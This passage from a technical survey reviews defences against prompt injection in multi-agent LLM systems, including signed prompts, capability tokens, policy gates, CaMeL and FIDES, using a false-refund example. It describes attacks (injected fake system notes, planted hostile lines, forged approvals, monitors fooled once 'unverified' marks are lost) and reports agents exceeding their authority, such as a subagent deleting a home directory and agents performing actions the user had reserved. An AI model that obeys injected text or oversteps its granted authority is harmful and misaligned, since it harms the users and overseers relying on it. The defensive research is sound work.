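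These services could supply the verifiable identity that the frameworks lack if the shop deploys each agent separately. The payment service could then accept requests only from the payments agent, so an attacker who took over the mail reader could not call the service directly. The false refund would still succeed because the request for it comes from the payments agent.

### Specification and deployment

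| System | What it supplies | What it leaves optional or to others | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP authorization, July 2026 | Tokens that work at only one server | Authorization as a whole, and any record of delegation | Before this revision, Zhou and colleagues found no authentication on 40.55% of live servers |
| A2A agent cards | A signature that reveals changes to the card | Signing, verifying, and deciding whose key to trust | More than 150 organizations support A2A, which does not show how many sign cards |
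| A2A messages | Encrypted connections and authenticated requests | Message signatures and rules for each action | Google Cloud requires the same permission for every message |
| SLIM | Encryption that relays cannot read through | The encryption itself, authentication and authorization | AGNTCY has released version 1.0, with A2A support in Python |
| Chapman's draft | Signed messages with a purpose and an optional expiry time | Authorization rules and links to real-world identities | A reference implementation exists |
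| OpenAI, Google and Microsoft frameworks | Places to attach checks | The checks on amounts and accounts | Depends on each developer's code |
| Cloud identity services | A verifiable identity for a deployed agent | Whether a permitted action is the right one | Agents that share a deployment may share an identity |

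## Does signing messages keep an instruction intact?

A2A messages are unsigned, but a signature would not have prevented the shop's loss, because the coordinator did write the instruction to refund 4,000 euros.

Instruction integrity requires an instruction to be unaltered, authorized and faithful, and each of these properties needs its own evidence.

| Property | Question | Evidence | The instruction to refund 4,000 euros |
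|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Has the text changed since the sender signed it? | A valid signature | Passes, because the coordinator wrote it |
| Authorized | May the sender order this action? | A policy that the sender cannot change | Passes if the policy allows any refund, fails if it caps refunds at the sum owed |
| Faithful | Is this what the authorized principal asked for? | The original request, or finance's own record of an approval | Fails, because nobody in finance approved it |

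### Linking each prompt to its parent

An agent working on a request writes further prompts for tools and other agents. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose signing each of these prompts and recording where it came from. An "authenticated prompt" contains:

- its text and an identifier
- the text, identifier and signature of its parent, which is the prompt an agent derived it from
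- the text, identifier and signature of the root, which is the user's original request
- a policy, made up of allowed resources, denied resources and constraints such as "read only"
- a signature over these fields, made with the agent's private key

Because each prompt stores only its parent and its root, it doesn't grow as the chain gets longer.

A derived prompt may add restrictions but never remove them. The system works out its policy from the policies of the parent, the tool and the organization:

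- allowed = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organization)
- denied = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organization)
- constraints = the strictest of the three

Permissions therefore cannot grow along a chain. At each step, the intersection adds nothing to the parent's allowed list, and the union keeps everything the parent denied.

Suppose a support clerk asks the shop's agents to resolve a complaint, and ordinary code looks up the order and gives the root prompt a policy that allows refunds of at most 40 euros. The deceived coordinator then derives a prompt for a refund of 4,000 euros, which inherits the limit. Code in front of the refund tool finds that the signature is valid but refuses the payment because it exceeds the limit. If the root policy had allowed refunds without a limit, the payment would have gone through, as it would with OAuth token exchange.

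Rajagopalan and Rao write that even an agent with signing keys can't gain privileges. Their proofs support this claim better than their printed checking procedure, which verifies the calling agent's signature and takes the policy from the request but never compares that policy with the parent's. The guarantee therefore seems to depend on trusted code deriving each prompt. A macaroon avoids this dependence because its chain of tags makes a removed restriction detectable.

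They also acknowledge that their mechanisms "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions", and that writing a complete and correct policy remains the hardest part. Optionally, a model can compare a derived prompt with the root text and score how far it has drifted. However, a prompt to refund an unhappy customer 4,000 euros would probably score as close to a request to resolve a complaint, so this check could miss it.

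They report detecting every attack in six categories with no false alarms, but they describe only representative attacks and leave the full evaluation for later publication. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the implementation extends the MACAW platform, so an independent test would be valuable.

### Signed fences inside the prompt

Rajagopalan and Rao let code block an action at the tool. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) instead uses signatures to tell the model which parts of its input to obey. Each part of a prompt gets a "fence", a pair of tags that state its type (instructions, content or data), its trust rating and optionally its source and time. A signature covers the text and these labels. A gateway checks all the signatures before the model receives the prompt, and rejects the whole prompt if any fails.

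An attacker can't forge a "trusted" fence without the key, but the model still has to follow the ratings, and current models haven't been trained to do so. Peh therefore added written rules, such as never treating untrusted content as instructions.

In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated restaurant reviews. Some reviews ended with a fake "system note" instructing the models to give a rating of 100. The injection succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts without fences, but never with fences and the added rules.

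This result gives little evidence about whether the signatures helped, because the fenced prompts also added tags and explicit rules about untrusted text, which the plain prompts lacked. Unsigned tags with the same rules might have worked just as well against these injections, which didn't try to imitate a fence. Peh tested a forged fence once, and the gateway caught it. Peh describes the work as a proof of concept that needs larger tests.

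Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) used the name "authenticated prompts" in *A2AS* five months before Rajagopalan and Rao did, but for a design closer to Peh's. Their framework puts integrity hashes, boundary tags and security rules into the model's context and relies on the model's own reasoning to apply the rules.

Fences would probably help the shop's mail reader, which receives the stranger's email directly. But the mail reader's summary is new text, so it needs its own fence. If the shop's code labelled its own agents' output as trusted, it would sign the false approval and send it on with the highest rating.

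### A signed list of requirements

A signature is more useful if code can also compare the final action with the signed content. Chen and colleagues tested this in an experiment with hypotheses fixed in advance. Their agents decide on invented business requests, such as whether to give a vendor access to a company network. Each request mixes two mandatory requirements with preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft. The preferences conflict with one of the requirements, so an agent that loses track of that requirement will tend to violate it.

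Only one agent, the orchestrator, reads the request. It writes a handoff for two workers, who each propose some of the settings, and for a merger, which makes the final decision. With a signed list, which Chen and colleagues call a manifest, the process works like this:

1. The orchestrator's model copies each mandatory requirement word for word and adds a version that code can test. "If 'security_review' is 1, then 'vendor_vpn' must be 0" becomes a logical condition.
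2. Code drops any item whose quotation does not appear in the request or whose condition it can't interpret.
3. Code signs the remaining list with a key that no model ever sees.
4. On receipt, code checks the signature and ends the run if the check fails.
5. Code tests the merger's decision against every condition. After a violation, the merger gets one chance to correct its decision. If it fails again, the system gives up without acting.

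The experiment included runs without an attacker and runs in which a relay harmlessly shortened the handoff to 120 words. In the three main attacks, the attacker rewrote a requirement as it passed between agents, used a false tool result to tell a worker that the requester had revised it, or used a false tool result to tell the merger that the requirement was only advisory. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made a decision that broke at least one requirement.

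| Form of handoff | No attacker | Rewritten in transit | False notice to worker | False notice to merger | Correct decisions, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% | 37.5% |
| Structured data | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 43.8% |
| Structured data, with a model as checker | 18.8% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| Unsigned list, checked by code | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% | 47.9% |
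| Signed list, checked by code | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% | 43.8% |
| Signed list with the correct requirements supplied | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.4% |

The signed list reduced unsafe decisions across the three attacks to 9.0 percent, from 69.4 percent with structured data. The signature itself helped only when an attacker rewrote the list in transit, because without it the code enforced the altered list. Signed and unsigned lists did equally well against the false notices, since the protection there came from checking the decision in code.

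The code also caught 78.7 percent of the bad decisions, while a model checking the same decisions caught 59.0 percent.

Much of this safety came from the system giving up without making a decision. With signed lists, it gave up in 39.6 percent of runs without an attacker. When someone had rewritten the list, it gave up in 97.9 percent of runs and never reached a correct decision. An attacker who can alter messages between the shop's agents could therefore no longer change a refund, but could still prevent every refund.

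Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. Signing again stopped all changes in transit. But these models seldom broke a requirement to begin with, so without an attacker the signed list led to fewer correct decisions. The rate fell from 97.2 to 63.9 percent with gpt-oss-20b, partly because the model produced no usable list for 8 of the 36 tasks, and from 91.7 to 77.8 percent with gemma-4-12b. If the model is capable and the connection between agents is secure, a signed list might do more harm than good.

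### One line before the signature

In the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues supplied the correct requirements themselves, and every unsafe decision disappeared. The remaining risk therefore came from how the orchestrator interpreted the request. They then attacked that step by adding one hostile line to the orchestrator's input. The line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it, or told the orchestrator to leave it out.

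| Model | Unsafe decisions with a signed list, no attacker | Unsafe decisions with the hostile line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Every unsafe decision under this attack came from a list that was already wrong when the code signed it. The test for exact quotations didn't help, because the attacker's line was now part of the text, so the orchestrator could quote it accurately.

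The false refund works the same way. The coordinator could quote the sentence "finance has approved 4,000 euros" word for word from the email thread, and the code would find the quotation, sign it and later confirm that the payment matched, even though the sentence came from the stranger.

Signed payments have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues cite research on AP2, a protocol in which agents sign their purchases. In that research, text in a product description led shopping agents to make purchases the user had not intended, and the signatures were still valid.

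To protect the reading step, Chen and colleagues specified checks to run between extraction and signing. Code must search the user's text for sentences containing words such as "must" and refuse to sign if the list doesn't cover one of them. The specification also calls for keeping the user's own words separate from forwarded text and asking a person to confirm items that authorize irreversible actions. When they applied most of these checks to the recorded runs, they blocked every unsafe decision caused by the hostile line.

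The checks also refused 45.8 percent of the genuine requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1 percent with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2 percent with gemma-4-12b. Most of those runs would have failed anyway. Of the 22 genuine requests refused with Qwen3-8B, 7 would have led to unsafe decisions, 11 had already ended without a decision, and only 4 would have ended correctly.

Chen and colleagues stress that the zero is a best case, because they took some of the words their checks look for from the attacks themselves. An attacker who phrased the line differently might get through. The study also used small models and short, artificial requests with requirements that code could test. They didn't try a flagship model, although OpenAI's low-cost GPT-5.6-luna was just as vulnerable in a trial of 12 tasks, where unsafe decisions rose from 8.3 to 75 percent.

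### An attacker who holds the key

The hostile line corrupts the signed content without compromising the key. If an attacker also gets the key, a signature no longer proves who approved a message. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this case in LangGraph in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. In their system, a supervisor directs each task, a researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the action, and an executor carries it out on a database of email records.

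The executor can make two checks. It can require a signed, single-use token that names the task, and it can look up independently whether a policy permits the action. The researchers gave the attacker the signing key and compared four arrangements over 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe:

| Checks by the executor | Result for the unsafe tasks |
|---|---|
| None | All carried out |
| Signed token only | The same as with no checks |
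| Policy only | All blocked |
| Both | All blocked |

Safin and colleagues bypassed review by replacing the validator with a routine that forged an approval without calling a model, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could deceive a real validator. The token was also certain to fail once the attacker had the key. The useful result is that the policy still worked after every earlier safeguard had failed. Safin and colleagues write that a signature "authorizes provenance, not permission".

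The policy in this comparison simply copied the researchers' own labels for safe and unsafe tasks, so it could hardly have missed an unsafe one. They therefore repeated the test with both checks on and a handwritten list of permitted actions, and this setup again blocked everything unsafe. They wrote both the tasks and the list themselves, and ran the four-way comparison only once. Tokens would still be useful against an attacker who doesn't have the key, but the researchers did not test that case.

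In a second attack, a retrieved document contained a forged approval, and a real model acted as the validator. It never approved an unsafe task, even with both of the executor's checks off, but the forgery caused it to reject 49.1 percent of the legitimate tasks. Adding a model call that removed claims of approval reduced these wrong rejections to 7.4 percent. The validator then approved 4.2 percent of the unsafe tasks, but the executor's checks blocked them.

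### Conditions that disappear without an attacker

An instruction can also lose its limits when nobody tampers with it. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions for later approval. In one task, the agents were to check supplier payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user agreed. They had tools to both prepare and issue the payments.

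Agents working alone carried out a reserved action in 0.4 percent of tasks, averaged over five models, compared with 0.7 percent for networks of equal agents and 11.7 percent for hierarchies, in which supervisors restate the work for the agents below them. The rate in hierarchies rose from 2.7 percent with one level of supervisors to 19.8 percent with three. Hierarchies also finished more tasks than networks, 97.1 percent against 86.1 percent, so a developer who measured only completion would choose the riskier design.

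More than 70% of the lost conditions disappeared at the first handoff, at every hierarchy depth. Deeper hierarchies didn't lose more conditions overall, but they had more agents that could act without those conditions. They also involved more handoffs and tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

GPT-5.6 Sol lost the user's condition in 44.7 percent of its multi-agent runs, as judged by another model, but its hierarchies carried out reserved actions in only 1.0 percent of tasks. Sol apparently avoided these actions even when its instructions no longer told it to. When Sol supervised cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano agents instead, the hierarchies carried out reserved actions in 24.9 percent of tasks. As in Wang and Mannby's experiments on forged files, testing only the strong model would have been misleading about how the team behaves.

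Xu and colleagues compare this with an incident from July 2026. A user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full file system access, which the request had not authorized.

Signing messages would not prevent a supervisor agent from dropping part of an instruction. A supervisor that leaves out "issue nothing until I agree" can still sign the shorter instruction, and restoring the missing words in transit would then invalidate the signature.

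### Facts survive, their limits don't

Summaries seem to lose restrictions more easily than facts. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, had models summarize conversations containing useful facts and restrictions on their use, such as "do not include in the final report". They scored how well the facts and restrictions survived, from 0 (lost) to 1 (intact). In summaries without a length limit, restrictions scored about 0.80. With a 25-word limit, they scored about 0.57, while the facts remained almost complete.

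The wording of a restriction also mattered. When the next agent received only a vague hint like "use discretion", it disclosed the private information in 38 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model. Explicit restrictions reduced this to under 15 percent. A structured list of who could see each item prevented every leak in 48 tests on each of the two main models. When the researchers put the wrong people on the list, 44 of 48 tests leaked. Like Chen and colleagues' signed lists, the structured list depended on its contents being correct.

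Such leaks also happen without handoffs. In one comparison, a single agent that could see all the restrictions disclosed private information more often than agents working from a summary.

In the false refund case, the most important qualification is that nobody has verified the approval. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured what happens when that qualification is missing. Eleven models acted as monitors that approve or refuse actions. Each saw the same risky action with the same statement that it was authorized, either labeled as another agent's unverified claim or given without that label.

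| Monitor | Approval when marked unverified | Approval when stated plainly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 99.5% |

Some other monitors approved nearly everything even with the mark, so for them there was little left to lose.

Ordinary processing often removed the mark. Models that summarized the messages dropped it in 10 to 13 percent of cases, and models that shortened them for storage in memory dropped it in 36 to 90 percent. Three monitors approved at most 5 percent of risky actions with the mark in place, but 57 to 81 percent after the messages had gone through both steps.

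A more careful summarizer kept some wording about verification 98 percent of the time, but monitors still gave approval 43 to 48 percent of the time. The summarizer tended to state the authorization first and put "Verification not available" at the end, where the monitor could not easily connect it to the authorization. Instructing monitors to reject unverified claims helped some models but made others refuse legitimate requests.

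The mark didn't help the monitors tell risky actions from harmless ones either. With the mark, Qwen2.5-14B refused every action in the test, harmless or risky. Hu recommends storing verification status in a separate field attached to the claim, so that models don't have to preserve it in prose, but did not build such a system. Most of the models were small and old by late 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

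For the shop, such a field would work like a trust label on the stranger's email. Ordinary code would have to set the field, or a deceived agent could change it.

### Narrowing too far

The rule that a derived prompt may only add restrictions stops agents from gaining authority, but an agent can still pass on too little of it. Xu and colleagues tested two ways of keeping a user's limits in force. In both, a separate model first writes a policy from the user's request. For each tool, the policy specifies what the agent may use it for and whether it may do so now, only after a further approval, or never. Code then checks every tool call.

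In one design, the policy stays outside the team of agents, and code compares each call with the original. In the other, each agent passes the policy on with the task and may narrow but never widen it.

| | Original policy | Policy passed from agent to agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions | Fewer with every model, but not zero | None |
| Necessary tool calls blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
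| Change in completed tasks | At most 4.5 percentage points | A loss of up to 36.3 points |

Agents that passed the policy on could not predict what the next agent would need, so they removed permissions the work required. For example, a coordinator might pass on permission to read an order but omit permission to refund it. The result counts against letting a model decide how much authority to pass on, but not against narrowing authority with fixed code, for example by intersecting existing policies as Rajagopalan and Rao describe.

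Two features of the tests qualify the original policy's good result. The system automatically approved every call that required confirmation, which may account for some of the remaining unauthorized actions, and there was no attacker. If someone had planted a line in the user's request, as Chen and colleagues did, the model that wrote the policy might have included it. The shop should therefore base its policy on the clerk's instruction and the order record, not the customer's email.

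### Evidence that the agent cannot write

The original request doesn't settle every case, because finance may approve an exception after the work has begun. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) proposes that a message should carry evidence for any approval it claims. In one example, an agent asks another to pay a refund, claiming that Alice has approved up to 200 dollars. Ghosh points out that signing this message with the requesting agent's own key would add nothing, because a lying agent "signs its own lie".

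In Ghosh's protocol, a separate service records approvals and tool calls in a log that the agents can't write to. The message includes the relevant record and a short cryptographic proof that the record is in the log. The receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never marks a claim as proven if it rests only on the agent's own report. The permission that comes with an approval can only narrow as agents pass it on. Sending the stranger's email would not create a record of finance's approval, so the receiver would mark the claim of a 4,000 euro approval as unproven at best.

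Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained a lie. The receiver rejected 626 of these, accepted 76 with a warning that a claim was unproven, and wrongly accepted the other 10. Plain A2A accepted all 712 because it doesn't check whether the content of a message is true. The figure of 10 assumes that the receiver heeds the warnings; a payments agent that treated "unproven" as good enough would still pay. Ghosh also designed both the protocol and the test.

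All ten accepted lies cited a real result that was out of date, such as a test that had passed before someone changed the code. The shop could lose money the same way if finance approved a large refund on Monday and cancelled it on Tuesday, because an agent could still present Monday's record on Wednesday with a valid proof. To catch this, the payment service would have to check finance's current decision immediately before paying.

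## Can authority be enforced outside the model?

A check just before payment protects the shop only if a deceived agent can't skip it or influence its result. Dantuluri and Sundi apply the same idea to whole systems. Their standard requires that even a fully hijacked agent stay within its delegated authority and be unable to use another program's stolen credential. Its actions must also leave a record that leads back to whoever granted the authority.

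A better model or filter can't meet this standard, because the standard has to hold even when both have failed. Some code still has to be trustworthy: the software that issues credentials, the system that identifies running programs, and the enforcement points outside the model where code can block an action.

### A new token at every handoff

To meet their own standard, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It combines ideas from OAuth token exchange, macaroons and SPIFFE. An agent has to ask the broker for a narrower token, whereas the holder of a macaroon can narrow it without help.

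The refund might go through the broker like this:

1. A support clerk logs in and opens the complaint. Ordinary code reads the order record, and the broker issues the coordinator a token for one refund of at most 40 euros to the original card.
2. The coordinator requests a token for the payments agent. The broker confirms that the coordinator is the rightful holder of the first token. It then creates a second one that expires soon, works only for the payments agent's workload identity and allows no more than the first.
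3. The stranger's email deceives the coordinator, which tells the payments agent to send 4,000 euros to a new account. The payments agent sends this request to the broker with its token.
4. The broker checks the signature, whether anyone has revoked the token, and whether the payments agent is its rightful holder. It then compares the request with the token's limits, refuses it, and records the chain of delegation in a log that reveals tampering.

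No model takes part in the last step. If an administrator revokes the coordinator's token, the payments agent's token stops working too.

The example depends on the limit set in step 1. If the coordinator's token had allowed refunds of any size, the deceived coordinator could have requested a token for a single refund of 4,000 euros. That token would have been narrower than the coordinator's own, so the broker would have issued it. The prototype also describes an action only as a tool and a resource, so the shop would have to add the limit on the amount.

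In tests, the broker stopped all four threats that Dantuluri and Sundi defined, along with 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction from a token. It also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. Since nobody can feasibly guess a valid HMAC tag, this mainly suggests that the code reads tokens without careless mistakes.

They also simulated 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. With one broad credential, a hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100. With the broker, it could perform 1.5 on average, which just reflects the size of the tasks the experimenters had delegated. More usefully, this number doesn't grow when a company adds tools. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, far less than a call to a model, though a broker on another machine would add network time.

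All these results come from a synthetic environment with no live model, so they don't show whether agents could finish real work with such narrow tokens. The code is not public. The broker also relies on workload identities, so it couldn't tell the shop's agents apart if they shared a process.

### ScopeGate: checking the values

Mellafe Zuvic built a control called ScopeGate that checks the argument values of each tool call without issuing tokens. It works through these steps:

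1. Refuse the call if the policy doesn't list the tool.
2. Refuse it if a restricted argument, such as the destination account, has a value that is not on the list of allowed values.
3. If the tool moves money, refuse the call unless the amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the tool requires a key that identifies the operation, so that repeats are recognizable, refuse the call when trusted code has not supplied one.
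5. Otherwise, allow the call.

Any error along the way leads to a refusal, whereas CrewAI's hooks let the tool run after most errors.

The operator writes the policy. No part of it may come from a model's output, even indirectly or during drafting, and it must stay fixed during a conversation. Otherwise, an injection that can change the agent's request might also change the rule for judging that request.

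ScopeGate blocked the payout change that LangChain had carried out in Mellafe Zuvic's audit, because the attacker's account wasn't on the list. The current version also blocked another 48 prepared attacks, which used tricks such as look-alike letters, invisible characters and strange amounts. An earlier version had accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") because it checked whether the value was greater than the ceiling, which is always false for NaN.

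In another test, a model acting as the attacker saw the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. It made 29 unauthorized requests, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless requests, but a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of harmless requests would still pass a test that small about once in 18 attempts.

Choosing the values for the policy is harder than comparing them. The test policy listed one merchant account, but the shop refunds many customers, each with a different card and amount. The shop would need ordinary code to write a new policy for each complaint from the order record before any agent reads the email. Step 4 also checks only that a key is present, so the payment service must still detect reused keys.

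### AgentCap: checking where a value came from

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines short-lived tokens with a check on where a tool call's arguments came from. The agent sends each proposed call and its stated purpose to a policy engine. If the engine approves the call, it signs a token for that action, and a gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the MCP server. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

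The engine records which values came from the user's task and which came from untrusted content. If the policy protects an argument, such as the recipient of a payment, the engine rejects any value that appears only in untrusted content. The account number in the false refund appears only in the stranger's email, so AgentCap would reject it even without a list of approved accounts.

The policy can also require one action before another, such as checking a balance before paying, and forbid an agent from holding two dangerous permissions together. An agent can pass on a token only for the same action and resource, and can't increase the token's lifetime or number of uses.

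Each agent also has a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 percent after every refusal or abnormal result. By default, an agent loses permission to make changes after two such events in a row and loses all permissions after three. This limits an attacker who keeps testing the policy, but it also lets the attacker disrupt the shop. A stranger whose emails caused three refused refunds in a row could disable the payments agent.

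Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo simulates office work, banking, travel and Slack. It had 949 attacks in this test, and InjecAgent has 1,054.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, unprotected | Tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
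| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

The policies had gaps despite the zeros for GPT-5.4, because GPT-4o worked under the same policies and got past them. A fully hijacked GPT-5.4 could presumably have done the same, and the untrusted-model standard is about that case.

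Without attacks, AgentCap reduced task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. The true reduction may be larger, because the researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies using descriptions of the same tasks they then tested. They ran each test once and did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Two other designs, CaMeL and FIDES, control which data may influence an action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both to a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern pairs a planner model that does not read untrusted text with a quarantined model that reads it but has no tools.

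According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from an email, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it and stores the answer in a variable tagged with its origin. Before each tool call, the interpreter can run policy functions that check these tags.

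Suppose the clerk asks CaMeL to refund what the shop owes on an order. The planner writes a program that looks up the order and sends the amount owed to the card on record. The stranger's email can't add a payment, because the planner wrote the program without reading the email. But if the clerk asks for "the refund agreed in the thread", the program will use the quarantined model to extract the amount, get 4,000, and pay it as planned. Only a policy function that rejects amounts taken from emails would prevent that payment.

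CaMeL was designed for one agent, and its protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. An attacker had planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The orchestrator's program put a summary of the records into its message to a notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as the user's request. The planner wrote a program that sent the summary to the intended colleague and also emailed it to the attacker. The shop would have the same problem if the coordinator pasted the mail reader's report into its instruction to the payments agent.

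Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks for each model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
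|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL, so the benchmark provides little evidence about what CaMeL adds for them. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the target, have succeeded against every frontier model in other tests. They also ran CaMeL without policy functions, so the results don't cover attacks that change an amount without changing the plan.

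On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, securing each agent with CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. With Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced completion by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by a further 0.85. Models that plan better seem to cope better with writing a program before seeing the data.

Multi-CaMeL works only when agents form a hierarchy and call one another like tools. It would suit LangChain's pattern of subagents as tools, but not AutoGen's group chat or agents that communicate through LangGraph's shared state.

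Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compared CaMeL with their own competing design. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, no attack succeeded against either design. An unprotected agent completed 66.3 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 64.3 percent for ToolFence and 43.1 percent for CaMeL. ToolFence took 1.6 times as long as the unprotected agent, and CaMeL took about 13 times as long. On a benchmark that hides instructions in tool descriptions, 12.3 percent of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, probably because its planner treats those descriptions as trusted.

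### FIDES: labels that spread

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label on each count:

- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- readers {Anna, Ben, Carl} + readers {Ben, Carl, Dana} = readers {Ben, Carl}

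The shop needed this rule for the mail reader's summaries. With it, a policy can require that an agent's decision to pay and the payment details depend only on trusted data.

If one untrusted email made the whole conversation untrusted, the agent could do little afterwards. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with the name of a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without the text entering its context. The planner can also query a quarantined model about the text and restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker may still influence that answer, but can't fit a new instruction into it.

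In a 2025 test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies turned on. Task completion fell sharply:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The loss would probably be smaller with a current model. Replacing GPT-4o with o1, which is also old now, raised FIDES's completion of travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent. Some of the loss would remain, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which these policies forbid when the file is untrusted.

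Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature, starting with version 1.3.0 of the core package. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), developers have to turn it on and label their data sources. FIDES treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted. If the shop forgot to label its mail-reading tool, FIDES would treat the stranger's email as the shop's own data. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

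FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model by default once a developer turns it on. If hiding is off, a single email makes the rest of the run untrusted. A payment tool that refuses untrusted content would then block the genuine 40-euro refund along with the false one, or ask a person to approve it.

### Misuse within a grant

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks the confused-deputy threat, but it blocks only part of it, because it allows every action that the token permits, even one that serves an attacker. For example, if the customer has accepted a replacement instead of the 40-euro refund, a hijacked payments agent could still send the refund, and the customer would get both.

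The same gap exists in the untrusted-model standard, which forbids an agent to exceed its authority but not to misuse the authority it has. Shi and colleagues therefore propose that permission should also depend on how far the system trusts the agent at that moment. It would allow an action only if

(trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) ÷ risk of the action ≥ a threshold.

After the agent read a stranger's email, the first factor would fall, and a risky action would need a person's approval. But somebody has to assign numbers to trust and risk, and an estimate of whether the agent's plan is sound could be wrong in the same way as a prompt injection filter.

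A narrower grant leaves less to misuse. Li and colleagues tested 285 unauthorized calls against grants with increasing detail:

| What the grant specifies | Unauthorized calls allowed |
|---|---|
| The tool | 89.1% |
| The tool and the source of its arguments | 81.1% |
| Also the stage of the task | 41.4% |
| Also the number of uses | 1.8% |

The grants never blocked a legitimate call. But the researchers had added to the test some calls made at the wrong stage and others repeated too often, and these additions largely explain the two big improvements. The result shows that each restriction stops the misuse it targets, but it doesn't show how common each kind of misuse is in practice.

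The five unauthorized calls that passed every check came from one banking task. The user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, so a check on where a value came from can't detect the problem. AgentCap treats the task as trusted, so it would have the same weakness if the clerk pasted the stranger's email into the task.

### Who writes the policy?

These designs depend on a correct policy, and policies have gaps. Some of the attacks that still worked against AgentCap with GPT-4o used arguments that the policy didn't protect, and others used fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

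AgentCap includes an analyser that can find some mistakes in a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because the requirements for that permission conflicted. It also looks for combinations that would let an agent read sensitive data and send it out. But it can't detect when an author has marked the wrong source as trusted.

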